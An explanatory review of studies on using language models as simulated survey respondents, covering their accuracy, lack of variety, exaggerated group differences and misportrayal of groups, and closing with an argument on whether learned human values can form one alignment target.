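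Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists use survey experiments to test whether a message changes people's minds. They randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare the groups' answers. Researchers can simulate this with a silicon sample. If simulated people who read a message rate their support for a policy at 5.0 out of 7 on average, and those who read something else rate it at 4.6, the predicted effect of the message is 0.4 points.

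*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate a representative range of Americans responding to the materials from 70 experiments. The experiments had nationally representative American samples, totaling 119,330 participants, and measured 469 effects. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

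The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results. This makes the finding stronger evidence than the vote predictions. You can usually predict someone's vote from their party, but not which of two unfamiliar messages will persuade them.

The predicted effects were consistently too large, which a correlation doesn't measure. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is 1. A researcher could safely use these predictions to choose the most promising message, but not to decide how many people to recruit. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a prediction three times too large leads to a study with a ninth of the people it needs.

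Park and colleagues found even greater exaggeration in five experiments their participants completed. When the simulations used demographic descriptions, the simulated effects were typically 8.2 times the real ones, and adding the interviews and survey answers reduced the ratio only to 4.9. The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real effects, but that figure depended heavily on one experiment with a listed effect of 9.45, while the others were all 0.90 or less. In the revision, no human effect is larger than 0.90 and the correlation is 0.92, although five experiments are very few.

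Predictions are also worse for some kinds of results. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, though pooled expert forecasts did no better. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. A message that persuades the old but not the young is an example of an interaction, so researchers need these results to learn whom a message works on.

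Training on past experiments may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, and the models' predictions improved even for studies not in the training data.

### Comparing simulations with ordinary statistics

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, doubts the value of silicon sampling but points out that it's possible to predict an election without talking to voters. If a silicon sample is a forecast, it should be compared with other forecasts, including very simple ones.

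*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with statistical methods, using a survey from Taiwan's 2024 election. For each respondent, three models with published weights received five demographic facts, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the national percentages for 14 other questions. They then predicted the person's answers to those 14. The statistical methods learned from the real answers of about 960 other respondents.

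| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression on demographic facts | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographic facts and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

A random forest is a standard statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Ku and colleagues emphasize that the best language model, Qwen, reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without seeing any respondent's complete record. But always choosing the most common answer reaches 80% of the random forest's accuracy, and the models had the percentages they needed to do that. Qwen improved on that rule by 5.5 points and the random forest by 11.7, so Qwen achieved a little under half of the random forest's gain.

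The demographic facts were almost useless on their own, even though they included party identification. Most of the useful information was in the 28 answers, just as the interviews had added much to the demographic descriptions in the American study.

Accuracy varied greatly by topic. The models did best on which party would most improve welfare, averaging 67.2% compared with the random forest's 66.3%. This test resembles the vote test in that the 28 known answers included answers to two closely related questions. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, the models got 23.3% right and the random forest 56.1%. The 11-point scale made an exact match equally difficult for both.

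Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that safety training pushed the models' answers to this sensitive question towards the middle of the scale. That should have made the answers less varied, but two of the three models gave more varied answers than real people did. It seems at least as likely that the models lacked information about how Taiwanese people typically use this scale, which the random forest could learn from its 960 examples.

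Simple baselines are also hard to beat by a wide margin when predicting groups' answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* tested a specialized system that runs on a laptop, using questions left out of its training. On average, 4.5% of its predicted answers for a group would have had to change to match the real distribution. The error was 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for giving every group the national percentages. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the specialized system.

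### Describing people by their values

If demographic facts are a poor guide to opinions, a prompt could describe a person's values instead. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. A language model took World Values Survey respondents' answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Twelve models then answered 35 other questions from the survey as these people. The researchers averaged the results to predict the mean answers of ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden.

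For most combinations of model and country, using the sentences was more accurate than naming the country or giving demographic facts. They helped most in countries such as Ghana, where the models' earlier predictions had been poor. They also worked better than listing the person's original questions and answers.

The wording mattered because models infer too much from a single opinion. A sentence saying that someone opposes homosexuality can lead a model to treat that person as conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues therefore asked for sentences that discourage such inferences, and predictions were worse without this instruction.

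Some of the 35 questions are close to the ten that the models already had answers to. For example, how important God is to someone helps predict how important religion is to them. But the improvement extended to most of the questions, including ones with no obvious counterpart among the ten. The more serious practical limit is that the method needs real answers from people in the country, so it can extend a survey to more questions but can't replace it.

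Simulated answers were also much less varied than real ones, a problem that Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found too and that the next section examines. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, but this also moves the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected for this with

new probability of option k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(β × k)

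where T is the temperature, k is the option's number on the scale, and β is whatever value keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a model answers a five-point question 1/4/10/80/5%, for an average of 3.84. A temperature of 2 alone lowers the average to 3.54. With the correction, the answers become about 2/7/15/57/19%, and the average is 3.84 again. To choose the temperature for each question, the researchers used people's real answers to all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones, though the method can't repair an average that was wrong to begin with.

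### Naming a country

Most users don't have survey data on the people they want to simulate, so they just name a country. Earlier studies found that this usually brings a model's answers closer to those of people in the country but can produce caricatures. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way the prompt mentions the country matters. They gave four models 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of country and language, such as Arabic for Jordan and Hindi for India. The models had to choose one answer to each question, and the researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far it was from the distribution of real answers.

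The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers, compared with asking the question in English without mentioning a country. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from Jordan" | "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
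| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country prompts worked about equally well. This fits the earlier finding that models can report a group's opinions better than they can imitate them. Gemini's result is less secure than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions when asked for a prediction, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4.

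Even with the best prompt, GPT-5.4's answers were 0.270 away from the human distributions on average. But a single answer can't match people who disagree, and in the earlier example of a 40/30/20/10% split, always choosing option 2 was also 0.27 away. Much of the remaining distance may therefore come from the method rather than from gaps in what the models learned, and an improvement of 0.073 could be a substantial part of what was possible.

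The prompts helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction improved the result for Britain by only 0.010. Asking Qwen for one moved its answers for all three Western countries slightly further from the real ones. The models' default answers are already fairly Western, so there is less for a prompt that names a Western country to correct, and the remaining differences are subtler.

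Models built for particular languages did no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at these predictions. Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from the real answers in the Arab countries (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved towards them by 0.114. Jais is much smaller than the leading models, so this doesn't show that local training is useless.

Naming a country helped all four models most with religion, where GPT-5.4 put the countries in roughly the right order. It helped much less with trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their country's institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

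## What simulated respondents get wrong

Describing a person or naming a country in the prompt can bring a model's average answers close to those of real people, but the simulated respondents can still go wrong in four ways. They can vary too little in their answers, combine opinions that real people rarely combine, be less accurate for some groups than for others, or portray a group as outsiders see it. A test for one of these faults can easily miss the others.

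### Good averages with too little variety

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate 7,530 people who took the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. The prompts gave each person's age, race, income, party, ideology and several other facts. GPT-3.5 rated how warmly the person felt towards groups such as Muslims and conservatives, from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated this about 30 times per person.

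For all 11 groups that the real survey also asked about, the average simulated rating was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient standard, but the simulated averages also put the groups in roughly the right order. The simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups. The averages were also less accurate within each party. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and errors of this kind were typically 10 to 20 points.

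Low variety in simulated answers matters when researchers use a silicon sample to plan a real study, a use Argyle and colleagues had suggested. Bisbee and colleagues considered a study testing whether partisans had become more hostile to the other party since 2012. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties had grown by 7.8 points in the real surveys (standard deviation 31.4) and by 12.5 points in the simulation (standard deviation 16.1). To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a study would need 129 people based on the real figures but only 16 based on the simulated ones. A study of 16 real people would detect the real change only about 15% of the time.

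Social scientists also use surveys to work out which traits go with which opinions, for example whether married people feel warmer towards Christians than unmarried people of the same age, party and income. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the real and simulated ratings. They found that 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the two, and that 32% of those (about 15% of the total) had the opposite sign. Even a small difference can be statistically significant with so many respondents, so the 48% probably includes some harmless errors. A reversed sign is usually more serious because it changes what a researcher would conclude.

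The results weren't repeatable either. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI updated the model. Ratings that were 0 in April averaged about 19 in July, and ratings of 100 fell to about 94. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model with published weights and keeping a copy.

The lack of variety seen in GPT-3.5 persists in newer models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 imitate each of 2,012 people from Singapore's World Values Survey sample 30 times, using 14 facts about the person. When asked whether immigrants fill important jobs, real Singaporeans averaged 1.24 on a scale where 0 means disagree, 1 hard to say and 2 agree. The simulated average was 2.00, so practically every simulated Singaporean agreed.

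The survey also asked how justifiable 19 acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For seven of them, including theft and bribery, the simulated average was 1.00, meaning almost all simulated respondents answered 1. The real averages for these seven ranged from 1.29 for terrorism to 2.51 for claiming benefits without being entitled to them. Some of the real variation may come from people who misread the scale or answered carelessly, which a simulation need not reproduce, but such errors are a less convincing explanation for an average of 2.51.

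### When the description decides the answer

A simulated sample can have too little variety within groups and too much difference between them. Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built simulated respondents from the attributes and values of 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, one for each person, and compared the simulated answers to 15 attitude questions with the real ones. The table sets the total variation in the real answers to 1.

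| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the description explains | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variation left over | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the description | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The study also found that the description explains 69.5% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's, which accounts for the second row for the models. Simulated people with the same description mostly agree with each other, whereas real people with the same description often disagree. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

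Randomness in people's answers can make their attitudes look less predictable than they are. But even if half of the variation in answers were random, the description would explain only 0.19/0.5, or 38%, of the rest, which is still far below 70%. Suchecki and Florès made a similar correction, and the gap remained.

Repeated answers to the same prompt varied only 12% as much as answers from real people with the same description, so asking the model again doesn't reproduce the differences between individuals. The models also relied heavily on a few of the facts they were given, usually the ones closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

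*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same exaggeration in four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. In the real survey, between 13% and 24% of people in each political category had a great deal of confidence in banks. A company relying on the simulation would wrongly conclude that Americans are politically divided over banks.

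Chen and colleagues also calculated how this would affect a decision about which group to target. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real one for American attitudes and 2.5 times for values around the world. The wrong group came out as the most extreme in 50% of cases for American attitudes and 72% for values around the world.

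These figures about decisions probably overstate the problem. The human shares come from the full surveys, but the simulated ones come from only about 100 people per question, and small groups differ by chance. If seven groups of 14 people all came from a population split 50/50, the highest and lowest shares would typically be about 36 points apart. Picking the wrong group also matters little when the real groups are nearly equal. But chance can't explain the largest exaggerations. With groups of this size, chance would make political views appear to explain around 6% of the variation in answers, not 60%.

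### Answers that no real person combines

Suppose a survey asks whether abortion should be legal and whether same-sex couples should be able to marry. Half of the real respondents answer yes to both questions and half answer no to both. In the simulated sample, half answer yes only to the first question and half answer yes only to the second.

| Answers | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
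| Yes, yes | 50% | 0% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 50% |
| No, yes | 0% | 50% |
| No, no | 50% | 0% |

Each question comes out 50/50 in both samples, so the simulation gets a perfect score on any test that compares one question at a time. Yet no simulated person gives the same pair of answers as a real one. A political party using the simulation to estimate how many voters support both policies would get 0%, when the right answer is 50%.

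Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, designed a test for this problem. They treat each person's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, so in the example each real person is 0.5 away from the nearest simulated one. The test compares two distances:

respondent coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

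Both distances are 95th percentiles, meaning that 95% of real people have a match at least that close. This focuses the test on people who are hard to match, while ignoring the most extreme 5%. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse. (The two-question example has no score, because real people there have identical neighbours and the bottom of the fraction is zero. With 100 questions, hardly anyone has an identical neighbour.)

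Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They formed hundreds of groups, such as women in their thirties, and had six models simulate 100 people for each. They also generated samples with ordinary statistical methods. The simplest method draws each answer independently from the group's real distribution of answers to that question, so a simulated person's answer on abortion is unrelated to their answer on marriage. A more elaborate method, the Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlation between each pair of answers.

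| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real shares and pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Real shares, each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, after correcting the shares for each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The table shows that the language models are worse than a second human sample, which is what silicon sampling is supposed to replace. But the statistical methods have a large advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were tested on, while the language models saw none of those people's answers. So the results don't establish that independent draws are a better way to simulate a population nobody has surveyed.

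The last row helps separate wrong combinations from wrong answers to single questions. Correcting each question's shares removed about a third to a half of the models' excess over 1 on the World Values Survey. The corrected models had the same shares as the independent draws but scored only slightly better, at 1.13 to 1.15 compared with 1.16, so what they had captured about which opinions go together evidently helped very little. The correction may be part of the reason, since it changes some answers at random and can break up combinations that the model had got right.

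The models also had little chance to be consistent, since each prompt included at most three of the simulated person's earlier answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko included all of them, the gap shrank for every model on both surveys. It fell from 1.21 to 1.11 for Gemma 4 12B on the World Values Survey and from 1.27 to 1.16 for Llama 3.3 70B on the Election Studies. Both results were significantly better than independent draws, but no model did better than the method that used pairwise correlations.

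Stronger models and more reasoning helped, but not always. In tests on a smaller set of groups, moving from GPT-5.4-nano to the full GPT-5.4 cut the gap from 1.27 to 1.20 on the World Values Survey and from 1.39 to 1.26 on the Election Studies. Google's stronger model did better than its cheaper one on the Election Studies but slightly worse on the World Values Survey. Setting GPT-5.4-nano to reason at length cut its gap to 1.21 and 1.25 respectively, and most of that improvement came from turning reasoning on at all. More reasoning made little difference to gpt-oss-20b. On the Election Studies, the best of these results are about level with independent draws, which had a gap of 1.27 for the same groups.

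Simulating more people also helps, but slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, reaching 1.00 would take at least 500,000 simulated people per group.

Some older tests based on correlations between questions can't detect this failure. One calculates each group's average answer to each question and checks whether the averages rise and fall together across groups. Shuffling the answers to each question within a group gives each person a random mix of other members' opinions but doesn't change the averages. Answers drawn independently for each question therefore scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 from comparing one half of the real sample with the other.

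The Singapore study used a different method and also found wrong combinations of answers. Lam and colleagues mapped the answers, placing two close together if the same people tended to give both. The maps for GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans looked little like the map for real ones. This was true both when GPT-5.4 answered the questions in separate batches and when it saw the whole questionnaire and answered everything at once.

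### Matching a culture and keeping its variety

A simulation that closely imitates a culture's typical member will tend to lose the disagreements within that culture. Common scoring methods reward this, just as they reward a model that always picks the middle of the scale. Under squared error, always giving the culture's average answer produces half the expected error of giving a randomly chosen member's answer.

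The over-determination results fit this pattern. The simulated Europeans were closer to the typical answer for their description than real people were, but they poorly predicted any particular person's answers. Suchecki and Florès also cite a study by C. Wang in which naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though the simulations still provided almost no information about individuals.

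Kumagae and Kaneko measured the loss of variety by turning their ratio round and starting from the simulated people:

reverse ratio = distance from simulated people to the nearest real person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

A reverse ratio below 1 means that simulated people are unusually close to some real person, but they may all be close to the same one. A sample made up entirely of copies of one real person would score 0. When a model has a low reverse ratio and a high coverage gap, its simulated people cluster around common types of respondent and miss the others.

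The stronger models' simulated respondents crowded more around typical answers. On the World Values Survey, the reverse ratio, which is lower when there is more crowding, was 0.99 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.69 for GPT-5.4. It was 0.83 for Google's cheaper model and 0.69 for its stronger one. GPT-5.4's simulated people were more typical than those in a real sample, but they covered real people better overall than the smaller model's did, so crowding and coverage aren't exact opposites.

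Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 didn't change any model's coverage gap by more than 0.033. But it raised Qwen3.5-9B's reverse ratio on the World Values Survey from 0.81 to 1.09, so the model's simulated people moved further from real people without getting much closer to the ones it had missed.

### Some groups, countries and periods come out worse

Overall accuracy can hide large errors for part of a population. Lam and colleagues describe another Singaporean study, by Tan and colleagues, which found silicon sampling more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. In the American study of feelings towards groups, simulated Republicans were too extreme, especially Black Republicans.

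A model may predict one group's answers less accurately because people in that group disagree more with each other, even if it has learned as much about them as about other groups. If 90% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone will be right 90% of the time for the first group and 55% for the second. A fair comparison should therefore measure the model's accuracy for each group against the highest accuracy anyone could achieve with the same information.

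Chen and colleagues compared models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best models only equalled it. On values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while models that had to choose one answer were right 17 to 25% of the time. Part of this contrast may come from differences between the tests rather than from models understanding foreigners worse than Americans. The tests used different questions, and only the American descriptions included political views.

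Errors about the past are harder to notice because today's values may look right. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* found that models located countries on the cultural map better than they traced the countries' movement across it. The models tended to place a country several years behind its latest surveyed position. They also captured only part of the change since about 1999, added movement to countries that had barely changed, and rarely reproduced a change of direction.

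The study identified changes of direction by calculating

straightness = distance from the first position to the last / total distance travelled

A country that moves 0.3 units towards secular values and then 0.2 units back has travelled 0.5 units but ended up 0.1 from where it started, so its straightness is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The finding about reversals rests on few cases, because only seven of the 40 countries were candidates for a reversal and the paths of 19 were too uncertain to classify. Even so, a researcher who used simulated respondents to fill in a missing survey year could easily get a smooth trend where the real one reversed.

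### Groups as outsiders see them

Most text on the web doesn't state its writer's race, gender or disability. Text that does mention such an identity may be written by someone outside the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) that a model told to write as a blind person may therefore write what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

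Researchers tested whether language models prompted with an identity answer more like people who have that identity or like outsiders imitating them. The study included 3,200 American participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Members of each group answered questions in their own words, and people outside the group answered as they thought a member would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to compare each model's answers with both sets of human answers.

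When models were asked what it is like to belong to a group in American society, their answers as White people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and measure. The same was true in 18 combinations for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The 24 results aren't independent, because the six measures score the same texts, but they agree across quite different models. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely comment on being White, so text about Whiteness often comes from others.

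On political questions, the effect was clearest for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women, and weak for White people. For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though such a person presumably has opinions about immigration that don't involve their vision. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, probably because those answers differed little between groups in the first place.

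The models also made each group sound too uniform. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only about three of them. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, but real participants described more varied experiences, including using both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature didn't solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4, before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

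Models often wrote more like Black participants when the prompt replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, perhaps because writers' names appear alongside their texts more often than their race does. Using names helped less for White people, and a name can't indicate that someone is blind.

Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problem as long as developers train them to predict web text that doesn't identify its authors. This is plausible for base models but less certain for current assistants, which go through much more post-training. The experiment would need to be repeated with them.

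### What the evidence allows

Simulated respondents are most useful when people will check the results before anyone relies on them. A researcher can test a draft questionnaire on a few hundred simulated people to find missing answer options, overlapping questions or instructions that don't work. Wang et al. and Suchecki and Florès both accept this use. Such a test will miss some problems, because a model may easily follow a long question that would confuse a tired person on a phone.

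Simulated respondents can also help people think of reactions to a product or policy, since a list of possible objections doesn't need to be representative. Wang and colleagues found that prompts didn't need to mention race, gender or disability to get varied answers. Random descriptions that mentioned things like pets and favourite meals usually produced the widest range. Another reasonable use is choosing which of several messages to test on people, since GPT-4 was good at ranking the effects of survey experiments.

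Estimating a population's average opinion is riskier. Simulated samples sometimes get averages nearly right, but it's hard to know in advance when they will. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024), an early attempt to repeat psychology studies, ran 14 with text-davinci-003, could analyse only eight, and reproduced the original result in three. More recently, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff) compared 2,000 American adults with a matched simulated sample and reported failures on both political and non-political questions. The report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial reason to prefer real respondents.

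Chen and colleagues recommend testing a simulation against real answers that researchers held back, and comparing it with a lookup table or a simple statistical model. They also recommend checking individuals, totals and differences between groups separately. This is sound advice, but it requires a human survey on a similar subject.

Suchecki and Florès think simulated respondents can support comparisons of broad segments of the population, but Chen and colleagues found that models greatly exaggerate differences between groups and sometimes show differences that don't exist. A simulation may be good enough to suggest a difference to test on people, but it isn't reliable enough for estimating the size of that difference or deciding whether to design a separate product for each group. The evidence also rules out using an ordinary silicon sample to decide how many people to recruit, to study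 disagreement within a group, or to predict a particular person's answers from a demographic description.

Replacing a hard-to-reach group is one of the least defensible uses of simulated respondents, though it is the most tempting. If few people from a group take surveys, researchers have little to check the simulation against, and an error could go unnoticed for years. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish the risk of invalid results from the risk of treating a group unjustly by misrepresenting what its members know and think. Wang and colleagues give the example of autistic people, whose preference for inclusion and less stigma has often been given less weight than the preference of relatives and carers for medical treatment. A simulation that learned mostly from relatives and carers could repeat this.

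Wang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as research that would expose participants to distressing material. In most other cases, a small human sample is better than a large simulated one. A random sample of only 50 people from the group would estimate the share who support a policy to within about 14 percentage points, 95% of the time. Simulating 50,000 people gives no such guarantee, because repeating the same model's mistakes doesn't average them out.

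## Whether "learned human values" can be one target

A simulated respondent has to match one person or one group. The hope that an AI system could behave well by following the human values it learned in training is more ambitious, because those values would have to suit everyone. It rests on four premises:

1. Training on human data teaches a model human values.
2. The values it learns are humanity's, not some group's.
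3. Those values form one ordering, from better to worse, that a system can follow.
4. A system ought to follow them.

Somebody has to choose an AI system's values unless all four are true, in which case training has already supplied them.

### Knowing what people value

To predict human writing, a language model has to learn a lot about what people value and how that differs between groups. In that sense, training teaches models human values.

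Knowing about values is different from acting on them, though. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that a model that has only been pre-trained tends to reproduce whatever patterns its training text contains, including harmful and biased speech. Predicting a scam email takes as much knowledge of people as predicting a warning about one. Post-training makes models behave better, but when models wrote essays to win funding for outcomes they had ranked high or low, the rankings had no detectable effect on essay quality.

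The best reply is that the argument only requires a system to know people's values, not to share them. A nurse can respect a patient's religious diet without sharing the religion, and a developer could similarly train a system to consult what it knows about people's values. This seems right to the extent that the knowledge is accurate. But unless there is only one set of human values, somebody has to tell the system whose values to consult.

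### Sampling more of humanity

By default, models' answers are closest to those of well-educated, less religious people in rich countries. A defender of the argument can say that this is a fault in the sample, which developers could fix by collecting text and ratings from more places.

Some evidence suggests that wider sampling would help. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets in which people rate content for safety or offensiveness. Of 1,062 candidates, only eight reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped the raters by the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, such as Latin America, and found that in six datasets the zone helped predict ratings even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. About 10% of the items were culturally sensitive,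 meaning that raters from some part of the map considered them unsafe but a developer who ignored culture would probably label them safe.

Raters from the same zone still disagree a great deal. Adding the zones to the statistical model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average, and adding demographics had a similar effect. Better sampling would make a group of raters more representative without making them agree.

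Even a perfect sample can't produce answers that match everyone. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B think that an eldest child should turn down a job abroad to look after ageing parents. On a question with two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the shares who say yes, so the groups are 0.6 apart. By the triangle inequality, a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

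distance(model, A) + distance(model, B) ≥ distance(A, B)

The model's two distances must therefore add up to at least 0.6. Opinion match on this question is 1 minus the distance, so the two match scores can't add up to more than 1.4.

| Share of the model's answers that are yes | Match with A | Match with B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 65% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
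| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

Between 20% and 80%, moving closer to one group means moving away from the other by the same amount. The Jensen–Shannon distance satisfies the same inequality, and both distances still satisfy it when averaged over many questions.

Maximizing the average match isn't a fair solution either. If group A makes up 70% of the population, 62% of the whole population says yes. A model that reproduces this 62% matches A at 0.82 and B at 0.58, for an average of 0.75 per person. A model that copies group A exactly averages 0.82, so a developer who trained for the highest average match would end up ignoring group B.

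Current models are far from this limit, however. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed more from every country than any two countries differed from each other, so a model that copied any one country would be closer to all of them than most of the tested models are to any. Developers could therefore make models more representative of everyone before they had to trade one group off against another.

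The inequality also applies only to a model with a single answer distribution. A model that answers one way for group A and another way for group B can match both. This is the strongest version of the reply that models know every group's views, but a system that answers differently for each group has many targets instead of one.

### Agreement on general principles

People may agree more than surveys suggest. Survey designers have little reason to include a question that everyone answers the same way, and researchers who compare models with people often select the most divisive questions. Agreement can be high when a survey asks about extreme acts, as it was when Singaporeans rated how justifiable terrorism is.

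International law shows some agreement too. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared models' answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The documents differ in emphasis (the African charter gives more weight to collective rights), but all four include commitments to dignity, equality and the protection of fundamental rights.

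This is a good reason to doubt that people who disagree in surveys also disagree about basic principles. But people who share principles can still rank them differently. Those who disagree about the job abroad may all believe in caring for parents and in letting adults choose their own lives, but disagree about which principle should give way. A system that gives advice needs some rule for deciding that, and preference training provides one by combining many people's comparisons into a single score.

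### How pooled comparisons can override a majority

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers. Sixty rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40 rank B first, C second and A third. The table shows how often each answer beats the others and the scores a standard reward model would learn if annotators compared every pair equally often.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
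|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 | 0 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest reward. The reward model assumes that

chance of preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of x − reward of y))

and it adjusts the rewards to fit all the comparisons together. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its real one. For B, the model predicts a win rate of 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to the same 1.40 as the real rates of 0.40 and 1.00. It therefore predicts that most people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

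Further training can magnify the error. In the earlier formula, training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(β × reward). If A and B started out equally likely, a β of 10 would make B 21 times as likely as A.

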